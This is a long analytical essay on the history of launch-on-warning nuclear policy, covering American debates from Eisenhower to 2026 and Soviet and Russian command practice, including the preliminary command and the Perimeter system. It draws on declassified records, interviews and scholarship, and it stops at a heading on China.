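American officials began discussing launch on warning before the United States had many missiles to protect. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor on President Dwight Eisenhower's science advisory committee, briefed Eisenhower on infrared sensors that could detect Soviet missiles as they rose. Wiesner thought the sensors could provide enough time to fire American missiles before the attack destroyed them. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive show that others objected almost at once. National Security Council planners thought it essential to avoid firing on a false warning, because nobody could recall a missile once it was launched.

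Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, reportedly rejected launch on warning. General Bernard Schriever, head of Air Force weapons development, had cited it as a reason to pay for MIDAS, an infrared satellite. A witness later recalled McNamara furiously telling Schriever that the United States would never launch on warning while he and President Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. This is one person's recollection, and it fits poorly with McNamara's 1961 assurance that fifteen minutes' warning was enough. But in August 1962 he did refuse to deploy MIDAS, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important.

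In 1968 the Strategic Air Command worried that a pindown attack would trap its missiles in their silos. Its planners thought "fire on warning" was the best military answer but politically unacceptable, and they expected the objections to weaken as warning systems improved. By the early 1970s MIDAS had developed into the Defense Support Program satellites. Blair recalls practicing launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. The United States had not adopted it as policy, and Melvin Laird, defense secretary until 1973, had said he hoped no administration ever would. A separate launch-on-warning option, using only Minuteman missiles, entered the American nuclear war plan on October 1, 1979.

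### How vulnerable were the silos?

Launch on warning became more attractive as the Soviet Union put several separately aimed warheads on each of its large missiles. In the early 1970s the Defense Department expected these warheads to threaten Minuteman missiles by the middle of the decade, while the intelligence agencies expected the threat later. *Insuring Survivability* (1980), a Heritage Foundation paper, quotes a warning from Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, that within a year or two the Soviet Union could put most American silos at risk with a relatively small part of its missile force.

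A Soviet first strike could threaten more missiles than it used. Aiming two warheads at each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos would take 2,000 warheads, which 200 missiles could carry at ten apiece. Each attacking missile would threaten five American ones, and the newest Minutemen had three warheads each. Paul Nitze, a veteran official who had become the best-known of those raising the alarm, used charts of such exchanges to argue that the United States faced a "window of vulnerability". A critic interviewed by WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, objected that Nitze's charts left out hundreds of American submarine missiles. The critic also thought the United States had created the weakness itself by choosing to put many warheads on few launchers.

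Some people doubted that a Soviet attack on American missile silos would work. *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981), a study for Congress, set out their reasons. Neither side had flown its missiles over the North Pole, where unknown variations in gravity might push them off course. The first explosions would destroy or deflect any warheads that followed too closely, an effect called fratricide, so the attack had to sweep across each missile field on a precise schedule. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, which had to work almost perfectly the first time. Others replied that twenty years of satellite measurements and test flights had made the errors well understood, and that American intelligence agencies still expected Soviet missiles to have a high probability of destroying silos.

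They also argued that deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed about the silos, not on American calculations. This is true, but it also supports the skeptics. Soviet planners would have known better than anyone how many parts of the attack could go wrong, and they would have been risking their country by launching it.

Congress would not assume that the silos were safe, and the alternatives were slow and unpopular. Carter had planned to shuttle 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that an attacker would not know which to hit. Reagan attacked the plan in his campaign and then spent months looking for a replacement. Medalia found that only launch on warning and "dust defense" were technically feasible ways to protect the silo missiles in the near term. In dust defense, the United States would set off buried nuclear charges near its own silos so that the debris destroyed incoming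 warheads. Launch on warning seemed less extreme by comparison, and in May 1981 the Senate voted $31.2 million for a sensor system that supporters said would make launch on warning easier.

### The case for keeping the possibility open

Brown had made the main argument for the option in 1970, when he was president of Caltech and an American delegate to the arms talks with the Soviet Union. If the United States could launch on "unambiguous" warning, he wrote, an attack on the Minuteman fields would be "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. He wanted the capability, but not necessarily a doctrine that committed the country to using it. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the government, also defended the option as a way to strengthen deterrence.

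Their argument holds even if the Soviet Union thinks a launch is unlikely. Suppose an attack would destroy 900 of the 1,000 Minutemen if they stayed in their silos. A Soviet planner who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a prompt launch has to accept a one-in-ten chance of facing about 1,000 missiles instead of 100. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said that the Minuteman force alone, launched on warning, could cause 80 million Soviet casualties. Few governments would accept even a small chance of such losses to destroy missile silos.

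Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials therefore wanted the Soviet Union to remain unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in the United States appearing irrational on this point. Pentagon officials considered a demonstration in which a satellite warning would trigger the launch of a Minuteman from a California test base. The deputy secretary of defense canceled it, perhaps because it was too controversial. The RAND analysts who had estimated Minuteman's seven-minute escape time reached a similar position in 1975. They recommended building the capability to launch on warning for its deterrent value, but they opposed announcing it as policy and thought the survival of the silo missiles did not justify a commitment to use it.

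Brown kept to this view in office. He approved a launch-under-attack option as an "interim measure" to strengthen deterrence, not as a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable.

### What the critics feared

Nitze was very worried about the silos, but he told a colleague in 1970 that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. The alternatives he saw were to build an American first-strike capability or to move the whole missile force to sea. He admitted the country might be forced into launch on warning anyway. Fred Iklé, who directed the US arms control agency, called it "accident prone" at the 1975 meeting and attacked it again in the Washington Post in 1980. Kissinger answered Iklé that the government could arrange its command system so that missiles never flew without presidential authority. This addressed unauthorized launches, but Iklé's objection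 also applied to launches a president ordered on bad information.

People's opinions about the reliability of warning could depend on which other policies they favored. In 1969 some opponents of missile defense, among them Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested launch on warning as another way to save the silo missiles. The Nixon White House, which wanted the defenses, prepared to dismiss the suggestion as "dangerous and irresponsible". Its analyst noted that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, but expected the new satellites to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, also opposed missile defense but did not take up Gore's alternative. According to Science for the People's *Launch On Warning*, York considered it technically viable but feared the consequences of a false alarm or a small accidental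 attack.

In 1978 a Pentagon study found that launch on warning might deter an attack but was not a workable way to preserve the missile force if deterrence failed. Every possible successor to the president would have to understand the warning system thoroughly, and authority would have to pass to one of them within minutes if communications with the president broke down. The study also concluded that a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

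William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, wrote the sharpest criticism in the fall of 1979, after learning that the war plan now included the option. In a memorandum to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, he argued that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack. He also objected that the American missiles would strike empty Soviet silos, along with some conventional military targets, and might provoke a major Soviet response. He added that if the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first explosions would destroy many of its warheads, an effect known as fratricide.

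The first objection is hard to settle. A false alarm at NORAD a few weeks later showed how easily a warning could go wrong, but satellites and other sensors helped officers recognize the mistake. Fratricide was a real problem, but planners could reduce it by changing targets or timing.

The most damaging point is that American missiles would hit empty silos, though Odom overstated it. If Brown was right that the Soviet Union needed only a small part of its force for the attack, most of its silos would still be full, but not for long. Garwin said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987) that Soviet leaders who had struck first would certainly be ready to launch their remaining missiles as soon as the United States fired back. No American missile could arrive in time to destroy them in their silos. An early American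 launch aimed at silos would therefore do little to protect American cities and might cause the Soviet Union to fire everything it had held back.

Odom sent Brzezinski a memorandum asking him to have the option withdrawn. Brzezinski probably did not pass it on, and in the 1980s planners expanded the option to include bombers and submarine missiles.

### Reagan's compromise

Reagan's directive NSDD-13, the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, addressed launch on warning in two sentences. The first rejected relying on it but required that Soviet planners be kept uncertain. The second ordered the military to be ready to launch bombers on warning. Both Brown's supporters and his critics could accept this policy because the president kept the option without committing to use it, and the Soviet Union could not count on the missiles still being in their silos when it struck.

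The White House could not create this uncertainty just by writing it into NSDD-13, which was secret. The directive's sentence about Soviet planners was missing from an earlier partial release and became public only in 2018. Soviet officials had to judge American intentions from what they could observe, including missiles on constant alert, warning satellites, exercises and the public argument in Washington.

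Ideally, a rival would think the government likely enough to launch promptly during a real attack that it wouldn't risk one, while the actual chance that the president would launch on a false warning would be close to zero. But the alert missiles and trained crews that make the threat believable also make a mistaken launch possible. A president could privately resolve never to use the option, as McNamara apparently wanted, but the next president might not feel bound by that decision.

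Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at the arms talks in 1970, conceded that Soviet uncertainty about American policy had some deterrent value and might help in bargaining. But he thought these benefits were outweighed by the danger of Soviet leaders wrongly believing that the United States would launch on warning. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, warned that the option of launching on warning could encourage one side to act too soon in a crisis.

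For the United States, the compromise probably added a little deterrence at a small but real risk. American submarines provided most of the deterrence and also gave a president good reason to wait. A state without survivable submarines could not get the same result by copying the wording. Its leaders might need to fire early, and its rival's uncertainty would then reflect an actual readiness to launch.

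### From the Cold War to 2026

Later presidents kept the compromise, though they often disliked it. In 1997 Robert Bell, of President Clinton's National Security Council staff, said that new guidance required American forces to be able to absorb a nuclear strike and not rely on launch on warning, according to a press report quoted in the encyclopedia article *Launch on warning*. As a candidate, George W. Bush said that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch. Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack in nuclear planning. Neither Bush nor Obama changed the alert posture of the silo missiles, and the National Security Archive suggests that they may have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon.

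The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) describes the Biden administration's policy, which still keeps the option to launch on warning without depending on it. The president's guidance directs the Pentagon to keep reducing any pressure to launch early. It also keeps the silo missiles on daily alert and requires forces that can attack an adversary's nuclear weapons.

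The second Trump administration has emphasized the missiles' strengths more. In April 2026 Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary of war, told Congress that the silo missiles were the "most responsive" part of the American force and also "highly survivable" (Kadlec 2026, *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*). His only evidence for the second claim was how hard it would be to attack the whole American force at once. If individual silos could survive a large attack, there would be little reason to launch their missiles quickly. The Air Force may also buy land for 120 new silos for Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman (Hadley 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*).

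Officials have also tied missile defense to America's ability to retaliate after an attack. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* (2025), Correll, then the nominee to lead Strategic Command, promised to help make the planned Golden Dome missile shield effective and "guarantee second-strike capability". A shield that protected the silos would reduce the pressure to launch early, though rivals might see it as a way to stop them from retaliating.

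### Why the option outlasted the fear

Doubts about its ability to retaliate cannot fully explain why the United States kept the option of launching on warning, since its submarines could survive an attack. Planners still had reason not to rely on submarines alone. The Congressional Research Service (1981) warned that a Soviet breakthrough in finding submarines or intercepting missiles was unexpected but possible, and recommended a varied force. That possibility was a good reason to have several kinds of weapon, but a much weaker reason to be ready to fire one of them within minutes, because the breakthrough had not happened.

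Minuteman's mission required speed whether or not its silos were in danger. In the early 1960s its main job was to destroy 600 "time-urgent" targets, chiefly Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, before the weapons there could do harm. Because some missiles would fail, planners assigned an average of 1.67 to each target, or about 1,000 in all. NSDD-13 later ranked Soviet nuclear forces first among its priorities for weapons. Submarine missiles could not easily take over this work at the time. Strategists assumed that these missiles could not hit anything smaller than a city, according to an article in The New York Review of Books, and Medalia credited the silo missiles with almost all of the country's ability to strike military targets quickly.

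The expansion of the option in the 1980s is the best evidence for this motive. Brown had first supported launching only the silo missiles, which was enough to save them. The Strategic Air Command persuaded him that the war plan's objectives also required bombers and submarine missiles, even though submarines at sea did not need to fire early to survive. Commanders may also have acted partly out of fear, wanting to send every order while their communications still worked because they doubted those communications would survive an attack.

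But the targeting argument has weakened, and the posture has barely changed. Submarine warheads are now accurate enough to destroy silos, and no one has given a good answer to Garwin's objection that the other side would fire first. The posture persists largely out of habit. Crews were practicing launch on warning years before the war plan had a separate option for it, and some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that the command system itself was designed for prompt launch. Changing the posture would mean rewriting plans and procedures that thousands of people have learned, to prevent an accident that has not yet happened.

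A current Pentagon review may test this explanation. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, who leads the review, wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation. The Association itself would drop the requirement because it gives Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* reports that Colby fears a regional nuclear war more than a surprise mass attack on the United States, which is the kind of attack prompt launch is meant for. If the Pentagon gives up most of its damage-limitation targets but still keeps the silo missiles ready to fire within minutes, targeting will no longer be a convincing reason for that readiness.

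## Soviet and Russian practice

Specialists on Soviet nuclear forces disagree about whether Moscow ever relied on launch on warning. Blair (2014) writes in *MAD Fiction* that Soviet leaders followed the United States into an "accident-prone policy" of launching in response to satellite and radar reports, because an American attack could have killed them or cut them off from their forces. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet designers built the command system to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and that the leadership considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but rejected it.

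The Soviet Union is the best historical test of whether doubt about retaliation leads a state to launch on warning, because most of its warheads were on land and American missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy them there.

Blair and Podvig had different kinds of evidence. Blair's 1993 book, *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, draws on talks with American and Russian experts, including Russian officers who had served in the rocket forces and on missile submarines. Launch officers know what they drilled, but they may not know what had to happen in Moscow before an order reached them. Podvig relies on two men who were closer to the design of the system, the arms industry official Khromov and Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet rocket forces who wrote a book on nuclear command and control. Khromov wrote his corrections in a copy of Podvig's book, which, as Podvig admits on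 Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, had borrowed American terms to describe Soviet plans.

Podvig also uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The papers record missile numbers, silo strength and test results, and are good evidence of what the Soviet Union built. For the rule on ordering a launch, though, Podvig depends mainly on Khromov and Yarynich.

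### What Soviet officers told John Hines

Hines (1995), a former US Army officer, interviewed retired Soviet generals, weapons designers and officials in the early 1990s for the thesis *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*. Several of them contradict Khromov.

General Varfolomei Korobushin gave Hines the clearest account. He had been in charge of control systems for the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles. He said his main objective was a system that could launch as soon as it detected an American launch, and he believed he had achieved it. Satellites would detect the attack about 30 minutes before impact, but officers would not treat it as confirmed until radar had traced the incoming missiles' path, about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. The launch order then took 13 seconds to reach every site, and the Soviet missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready.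 If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, the missiles would still leave almost three minutes before the first warhead landed.

Korobushin called this an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, which Hines defines as a launch on detection, in which Soviet missiles pass the American ones in mid-air. Khromov used the same term for a launch ordered only after the first explosions, and kept *vstrechnyy udar* for launch on warning. A Soviet officer's statement that his country planned an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* is therefore ambiguous unless he also says whether the missiles would leave before or after the first explosion. Korobushin plainly meant before. The lecturers at the General Staff's Voroshilov Academy between 1973 and 1975 seem to have meant the same, since they taught that the Soviet strike should leave before American weapons hit their targets and that warning should reach the high command within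 three to four minutes.

Korobushin's account calls for some caution, because General Iurii Kirshin, who had worked in the General Staff, told Hines that Korobushin knew the technology very well but would not necessarily have known the plans behind his orders. Kirshin recommended General Andrian Danilevich, who had directed the writing of the General Staff's secret three-volume work on strategy. Danilevich said that by 1980 the Soviet Union had given up preemption, meaning a first strike to forestall an expected attack, which left two options, the *otvetnyy* strike after ride-out and the *otvetno-vstrechnyy* strike. His account fits either reading of *otvetno-vstrechnyy*.

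The disagreement is narrower than it first looks, because Podvig accepts that the Soviet system made a launch on radar and satellite data technically possible. He denies that anybody in authority counted on it. Korobushin's testimony is strong evidence that the ability existed and that some senior officers expected to use it, but weaker evidence of what the political leadership would have allowed.

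### From striking first to riding out an attack

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union could not have launched on warning. Danilevich told Hines that crews needed five to six hours to fuel a missile and another two to three to fit its warhead. An attack would have destroyed the missiles on the ground, and planners expected little to survive, so they planned to preempt. They were also influenced by memories of 1941. Andrei Grechko, defense minister until 1976, reportedly did not want to repeat the mistake of waiting to be attacked.

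The first serious review of Soviet strategy came in the late 1960s, after a quarrel among missile designers so bitter that people called it the "small civil war". Each design bureau wanted the government to buy its missile, and each missile suited a different strategy. A high-level commission recommended ride-out, or a "deep second strike". In July 1969 the leadership met near Yalta to decide. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that choosing a missile meant choosing a doctrine and that the country needed an effective second strike. The leaders could not choose between the two missiles on offer and ordered both, but they settled on retaliation.

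Igor Illarionov, who attended, told Hines that this was also the first serious discussion of launching under attack, and Hines believes the decision led to that doctrine. In Podvig's account, however, the leadership rejected launch on warning in favor of riding out an attack, and took up launching during an attack only in the early 1980s.

Riding out an attack required stronger silos, which many in the military did not want to pay for. At a meeting in 1966, a deputy defense minister objected that the same money would buy 72 more launchers. Iurii Mozzhorin, who ran the leading missile research institute, replied that they could have even more if they built them out of wood. Mozzhorin won, but the work was slow. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that in 1979 only about a quarter of the 1,398 silos could withstand 1,500 pounds per square inch, and 41 percent could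 withstand no more than 150. American intelligence estimated that Soviet silos could withstand at least 5,000.

Soviet radars stood on Soviet territory and detected incoming missiles late, which was a strong reason not to depend on warning. The first network of warning radars was completed only at the end of the 1970s, and the satellites entered full service in 1982. Podvig argues that even then the satellites gave leaders no more time to decide, because leaders who wanted independent confirmation still had to wait for the radars. The operators also knew that the equipment was unreliable.

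Korobushin's figure of 14 minutes is consistent with Podvig's account of the geography, but Korobushin concluded that it was enough time and Podvig concluded the opposite. It may have been enough for missiles fired from the American Midwest at Soviet silos, if the leaders were awake, together and decisive, but it was not enough for missiles fired from a submarine in nearby waters, whose whole flight might last little longer than 14 minutes.

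### Missiles that could fly through an attack

By the early 1980s, riding out an attack before retaliating looked less safe because new American missiles were more accurate. The Soviet Union responded by preparing for an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, which in Khromov's usage means a launch after the first detonations. Even then, Khromov regarded riding out the attack as the primary option because it was easier to carry out and gave leaders more time. Having both plans would make an attacker less sure of success.

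Launching during an attack saves missiles only if the attacking warheads arrive at different times. Submarine missiles might explode over Moscow and the radar sites after about 15 minutes, while the land-based missiles aimed at the silos were still a quarter of an hour away. The explosions would prove that the attack was real while there was still some time to fire. But an attacker could remove most of that time by delaying its submarine launches so that all the warheads landed together.

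The missiles also had to survive being fired in the middle of a nuclear attack. Podvig reports, from Kataev's papers, that Soviet nuclear tests in the late 1970s showed that electronics were the weak point. Engineers then spent years redesigning guidance systems around radiation-resistant components that performed worse and broke down more often. The R-36M2, a heavy silo missile that entered service in 1988, had a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. Khromov said this program cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s.

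This spending is the best physical evidence for Podvig's side. A government that expects to launch its missiles before the first warhead lands has much less reason to pay for missiles that can fly through nuclear explosions. It still has some reason, because explosions overhead could also damage missiles launched on warning. Korobushin argued that the Soviet Union would not have spent billions of rubles on a fast control system and missiles that were ready in 60 seconds unless it meant to fire before impact. But launching in the middle of an attack requires the same speed, so fast missiles are consistent with either plan.

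### The preliminary command

In peacetime, Soviet launch systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig describes a procedure with several steps before that changed.

1. The warning system raised an alarm and graded it, for instance as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". Command centers evaluated the alarm on its way to the General Staff, although some alarms may have gone up automatically.
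2. The duty officer at the General Staff called the leaders together over a secure network named Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the general secretary (now the president), the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they used portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases" named Cheget, to send a preliminary command. This connected the circuits through which a launch order could travel. It did not launch anything.
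4. The General Staff waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then give the launch order, or decide not to. They might have let a single missile or even a single explosion pass as an accident.

The preliminary command splits the decision to launch into two steps. A mistaken preliminary command does far less harm than a mistaken launch, because leaders can stand the forces down if no explosions follow. They can therefore risk sending it on weak evidence, much as the United States can risk sending its bombers into the air. For this reason, Podvig thinks the best-known false alarms, in September 1983 and January 1995, could at worst have led to a preliminary command.

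The step carried some danger. It gave a reserve command post conditional authority to launch, and if American intelligence had noticed Soviet forces raising their readiness, Washington might have thought they were preparing to attack. But if the leadership really was willing to wait, no Soviet leader faced an American president's choice between launching within minutes and losing the silo missiles. The general secretary also almost certainly could not order a launch alone.

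Blair's *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a paper from the late 1990s, describes a faster procedure. In his account, the president had about ten minutes to decide, the whole sequence from detection to lift-off took less than 15, and the Russians drilled it regularly. The General Staff could send codes to the crews or launch the land-based missiles by remote control from its own war rooms. Blair does not mention waiting for explosions as part of launch on warning. The two descriptions agree on much of the machinery, including the suitcases and the leaders' conference, but differ over step four, the wait for an explosion. A Western observer watching a drill could hardly have told whether the officers in Moscow were supposed to wait for one, since drills involve no explosions.

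### Perimeter and the automatic option

Waiting for explosions before retaliating is risky because the first ones may kill the leaders. American commanders had advance authority to act in such an emergency. Soviet leaders disliked delegation, which went against a political culture of tight central control, and looked for a technical solution.

The Soviet Union's main answer to doubts about retaliation was Perimeter, a system that used command missiles carrying radio transmitters in place of warheads. Once in flight, these missiles would send the launch order to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. Korobushin said that the command missiles' own silos could withstand about 3,400 pounds per square inch, more than twice as much as the strongest ordinary silos. Kataev remembered the system as operational by the early 1980s at the latest, but his papers first list it in 1984, with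 six command missiles.

A person still had to fire the command missiles. Podvig says the preliminary command authorized at least one reserve post to do so, provided it had detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. How much freedom the reserve post's officers had is unknown.

Accounts conflict on whether Perimeter could make the final launch decision automatically, as its nickname, the Dead Hand, suggests. Korobushin and Kataev told Hines that it could. They said that leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, and that sensors detecting light, shock, radiation and air pressure would then fire the command missiles without human involvement. Others denied that this mode ever existed. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist who said he had helped to design it, recalled that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on Korobushin's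 own advice. Danilevich said that the military thought automatic triggers too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing them.

The documents support Surikov and Danilevich. Podvig reports that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and telling the adversary so. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. This also counts against Korobushin's reliability on launch on warning, though not decisively. Control systems were his job, and he may have described what he had built more accurately than what his superiors had approved.

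Perimeter made it safer for Soviet leaders to wait. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if Moscow is destroyed has less reason to launch missiles because of a radar report. But the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States, and Perimeter could do little to deter a decapitating strike while the other side did not know about it, so it mainly served to reassure the people who would have had to decide whether to launch.

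### How much the Soviet Union expected to survive

Green and Long argue in "The MAD Who Wasn't There" that Soviet leaders in the later Cold War were not confident of mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. The leaders feared that American advances would leave them unable to retaliate.

Hines's interviews provide evidence of this doubt. Danilevich said mutual assured destruction was only a theoretical conclusion, because nobody could guarantee that a retaliatory strike would be launched or do enough damage. The Soviets estimated that greater accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only two percent of its missiles after a full-scale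 attack.

The known estimates do not measure the same thing.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | What would be left |
|---|---|---|
| Kataev's papers, on the position in 1979 | Silo missiles available to retaliate | About 300 of 1,398 |
| Kalashnikov | Missiles the Soviet Union could launch after a full-scale attack | 2 percent |
| The rocket forces' research institute | Retaliatory weapons the Soviet Union could launch | 10 percent |
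| A Soviet document on mobile missiles | Mobile launchers that would survive | About 15 percent, enough to destroy 80 American targets |

If Kalashnikov's two percent applied to a force of about 1,400 missiles, about 28 would launch. The much higher figure in the first row comes from a calculation of how many silos would withstand an attack. Kalashnikov worried instead that too few missiles would receive the launch order, a problem that better silos could not fix. He complained, for example, that a single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East. His report led to some modernization of the command system, and Perimeter was meant to address the same problem.

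The last row of the table matters most for the link between fear and posture. The Soviet military expected to lose about 85 percent of its mobile launchers but could still plan on retaliation, because it wanted to destroy relatively few targets. Podvig concludes that Soviet forces were under no "use them or lose them" pressure. This goes a little too far, since officers who expected to launch two percent of their missiles plainly felt some pressure. But the case shows that heavy expected losses do not by themselves force a government to fire early. The decision depends on whether enough missiles would survive, and Soviet planners seem to have considered a smaller surviving force sufficient than American planners did.

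The strongest testimony on the other side comes from Surikov, who told Hines that the General Staff never really accepted a purely retaliatory strike because it doubted that its command system would survive. He said it kept planning to launch either on warning or before an attack had begun. Surikov was a missile specialist reporting what the General Staff thought, so his testimony should count for less than that of Danilevich, who did not describe retaliation as a pretense.

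The Soviet Union also tried to reduce the threat by negotiation. By American estimates, about 75 percent of its strategic warheads in 1980 were on land-based missiles and 20 percent on submarines, compared with 24 percent and 50 percent for the United States. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the START arms talks, shows that Moscow wanted limits on accurate American missiles and on missile defenses so that it could still do unacceptable damage after an American first strike. The 1991 treaty left the American advantages mostly unconstrained and cut the Soviet missiles that Washington most disliked.

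Doubt about retaliation pushed the Soviet Union to plan for an earlier launch. As American missiles became more accurate, it moved from riding out an attack toward launching during one, as the theory predicts. But it spent much of its money on mobile missiles, hardened electronics and command links, which are most useful to a state that expects some warheads to land before it launches. Podvig's evidence indicates that the shift stopped short of launch on warning, but it went further if Korobushin was right about what his superiors intended.

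### Six minutes to Moscow

The separate fear of decapitation was worst between 1981 and 1984. The United States was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told a West German politician in January 1983 that the missiles could reach Soviet territory in close to six minutes, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). Kataev told Hines that the Pershings' only possible target was the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most of the Soviet missiles.

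Launch on warning is useless against an attack that arrives in six minutes, because under Korobushin's timetable the leaders' decision alone could take ten. The Soviet Union therefore looked for warning before any missile was launched. As head of the KGB in 1981, Andropov had begun Operation RYaN (the Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack"). Its agents watched for signs of Western preparations, such as the amount of blood in blood banks and the activities of church leaders. Many of these signs would have been very poor indicators. In a directive of February 1983, the KGB said that RYaN should lengthen the "period of anticipation" that the Soviet Union needed for retaliatory measures, which the National Security Archive takes to mean a preemptive strike.

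According to Blair, the Soviets also developed and tested a link that would have let the top political leaders launch part of the land-based force without the General Staff. Bypassing the General Staff would have saved a few minutes, but it would also have removed the people most likely to notice a mistake. Blair described the test as part of a set of measures that Moscow had considered, and nothing in his account suggests that the link entered service.

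Witnesses disagree about how close this came to war. The Central Committee's defense department kept people on duty at night because it regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period. General Victor Yesin, then serving in the rocket forces, recalled that his unit went on combat alert during Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983. In the interviews that Hines, Mishulovich and Shull collected in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, Danilevich remembered great tension but said there was never a war scare in the General Staff. He thought the KGB exaggerated what it did not understand. The National Security Archive, which takes the danger seriously, found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

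These accounts can all be true. The General Staff could interpret a NATO exercise better than the KGB could, but Andropov, who would have been on the conference call, had come from the KGB.

Any Soviet leader might also have struggled to decide within minutes whether to launch. In 1972 officers showed Leonid Brezhnev a simulated American first strike that left 80 million Soviet citizens dead and 85 percent of industry destroyed, then asked him to press a button that would launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev trembled and repeatedly asked Grechko, "this is definitely an exercise?" The political leaders took part in no nuclear exercise after that until at least 1990, and the military seriously doubted that they would act in time. A plan that required them to decide within ten minutes of a radar report would have been a poor one regardless of the technology.

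### Russia since 1991

The Soviet collapse made Russia's nuclear forces more vulnerable and weakened its early warning. Blair wrote that in the late 1990s Russia usually had two of its 26 missile submarines at sea and one or two of its roughly 40 regiments of truck-mounted missiles hidden in the field, with the other trucks in garages. He believed that the General Staff feared only tens of weapons could respond after a systematic attack, and that Russia therefore relied on launch on warning more heavily than the United States did. Crews of docked submarines had shown that they could fire within 9 to 15 minutes of an order.

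Only three of Russia's nine modern warning radars were working, and its satellites did not cover the oceans. Blair thought these gaps made launch on warning, already a dangerous policy, more dangerous. They are also a reason to doubt that Russian officers would have trusted it. Blair himself noted that the officers recognized the problem, and that Russia was spending scarce money on deep command bunkers and on improving Perimeter. Both would make Russia better able to wait instead of launching on warning.

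Russian leaders have since spoken more openly about firing on warning. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would respond to an attack once its warning system had detected it, and that the aggressors would then "simply perish". He called this an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, the term that Khromov and Korobushin had used in different senses. On his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig agrees that Putin's scenario looks like launch on warning, but would take the words "with a pinch of salt".

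The official doctrine is stronger evidence for launch on warning. In the 2020 version, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking it or its allies. In 2024 the government added "reliable data on the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which extends the right to cover attacks by aircraft. Neither passage requires an explosion first. Podvig reads them as clearly allowing a launch based on warning data alone.

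Russia's doctrine permits launch on warning but does not show whether Russia would do it in practice. Russia uses the doctrine to tell foreign governments when it might use nuclear weapons, and it benefits if they think their missiles would hit empty silos. The United States also tried for decades to keep adversaries unsure whether it would launch on warning, while denying that it relied on doing so. The doctrine does not specify how many sensors must agree before data count as reliable, or what officers should do after the leaders send a preliminary command. Those rules are in secret procedures and in the design of the command system. Soviet declarations were also a poor guide to practice. Moscow promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, a year after its intelligence service had begun looking for signs of a Western attack that Moscow might have to preempt.

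Podvig thinks practice has changed little, mainly because of geography. Better radars and satellites make warning more reliable, but they do not increase the distance from Russia's radars to the targets of an attack, or from American submarines to Russia. The argument shows that launch on warning would be very risky for Russia, but it does not rule the plan out, because governments sometimes adopt risky plans. Podvig concedes that nobody outside the system knows whether Russia has the option today.

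Historians have not settled whether Russia would launch on warning, so American planners have to allow for both possibilities. If Russia did, an attack on its silos would mostly hit empty ones, but if it waited for the first explosions, a well-timed attack might destroy far more missiles. Russian doctrine is presumably intended to make American planners consider both outcomes.

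## China's move toward early-warning counterstrike

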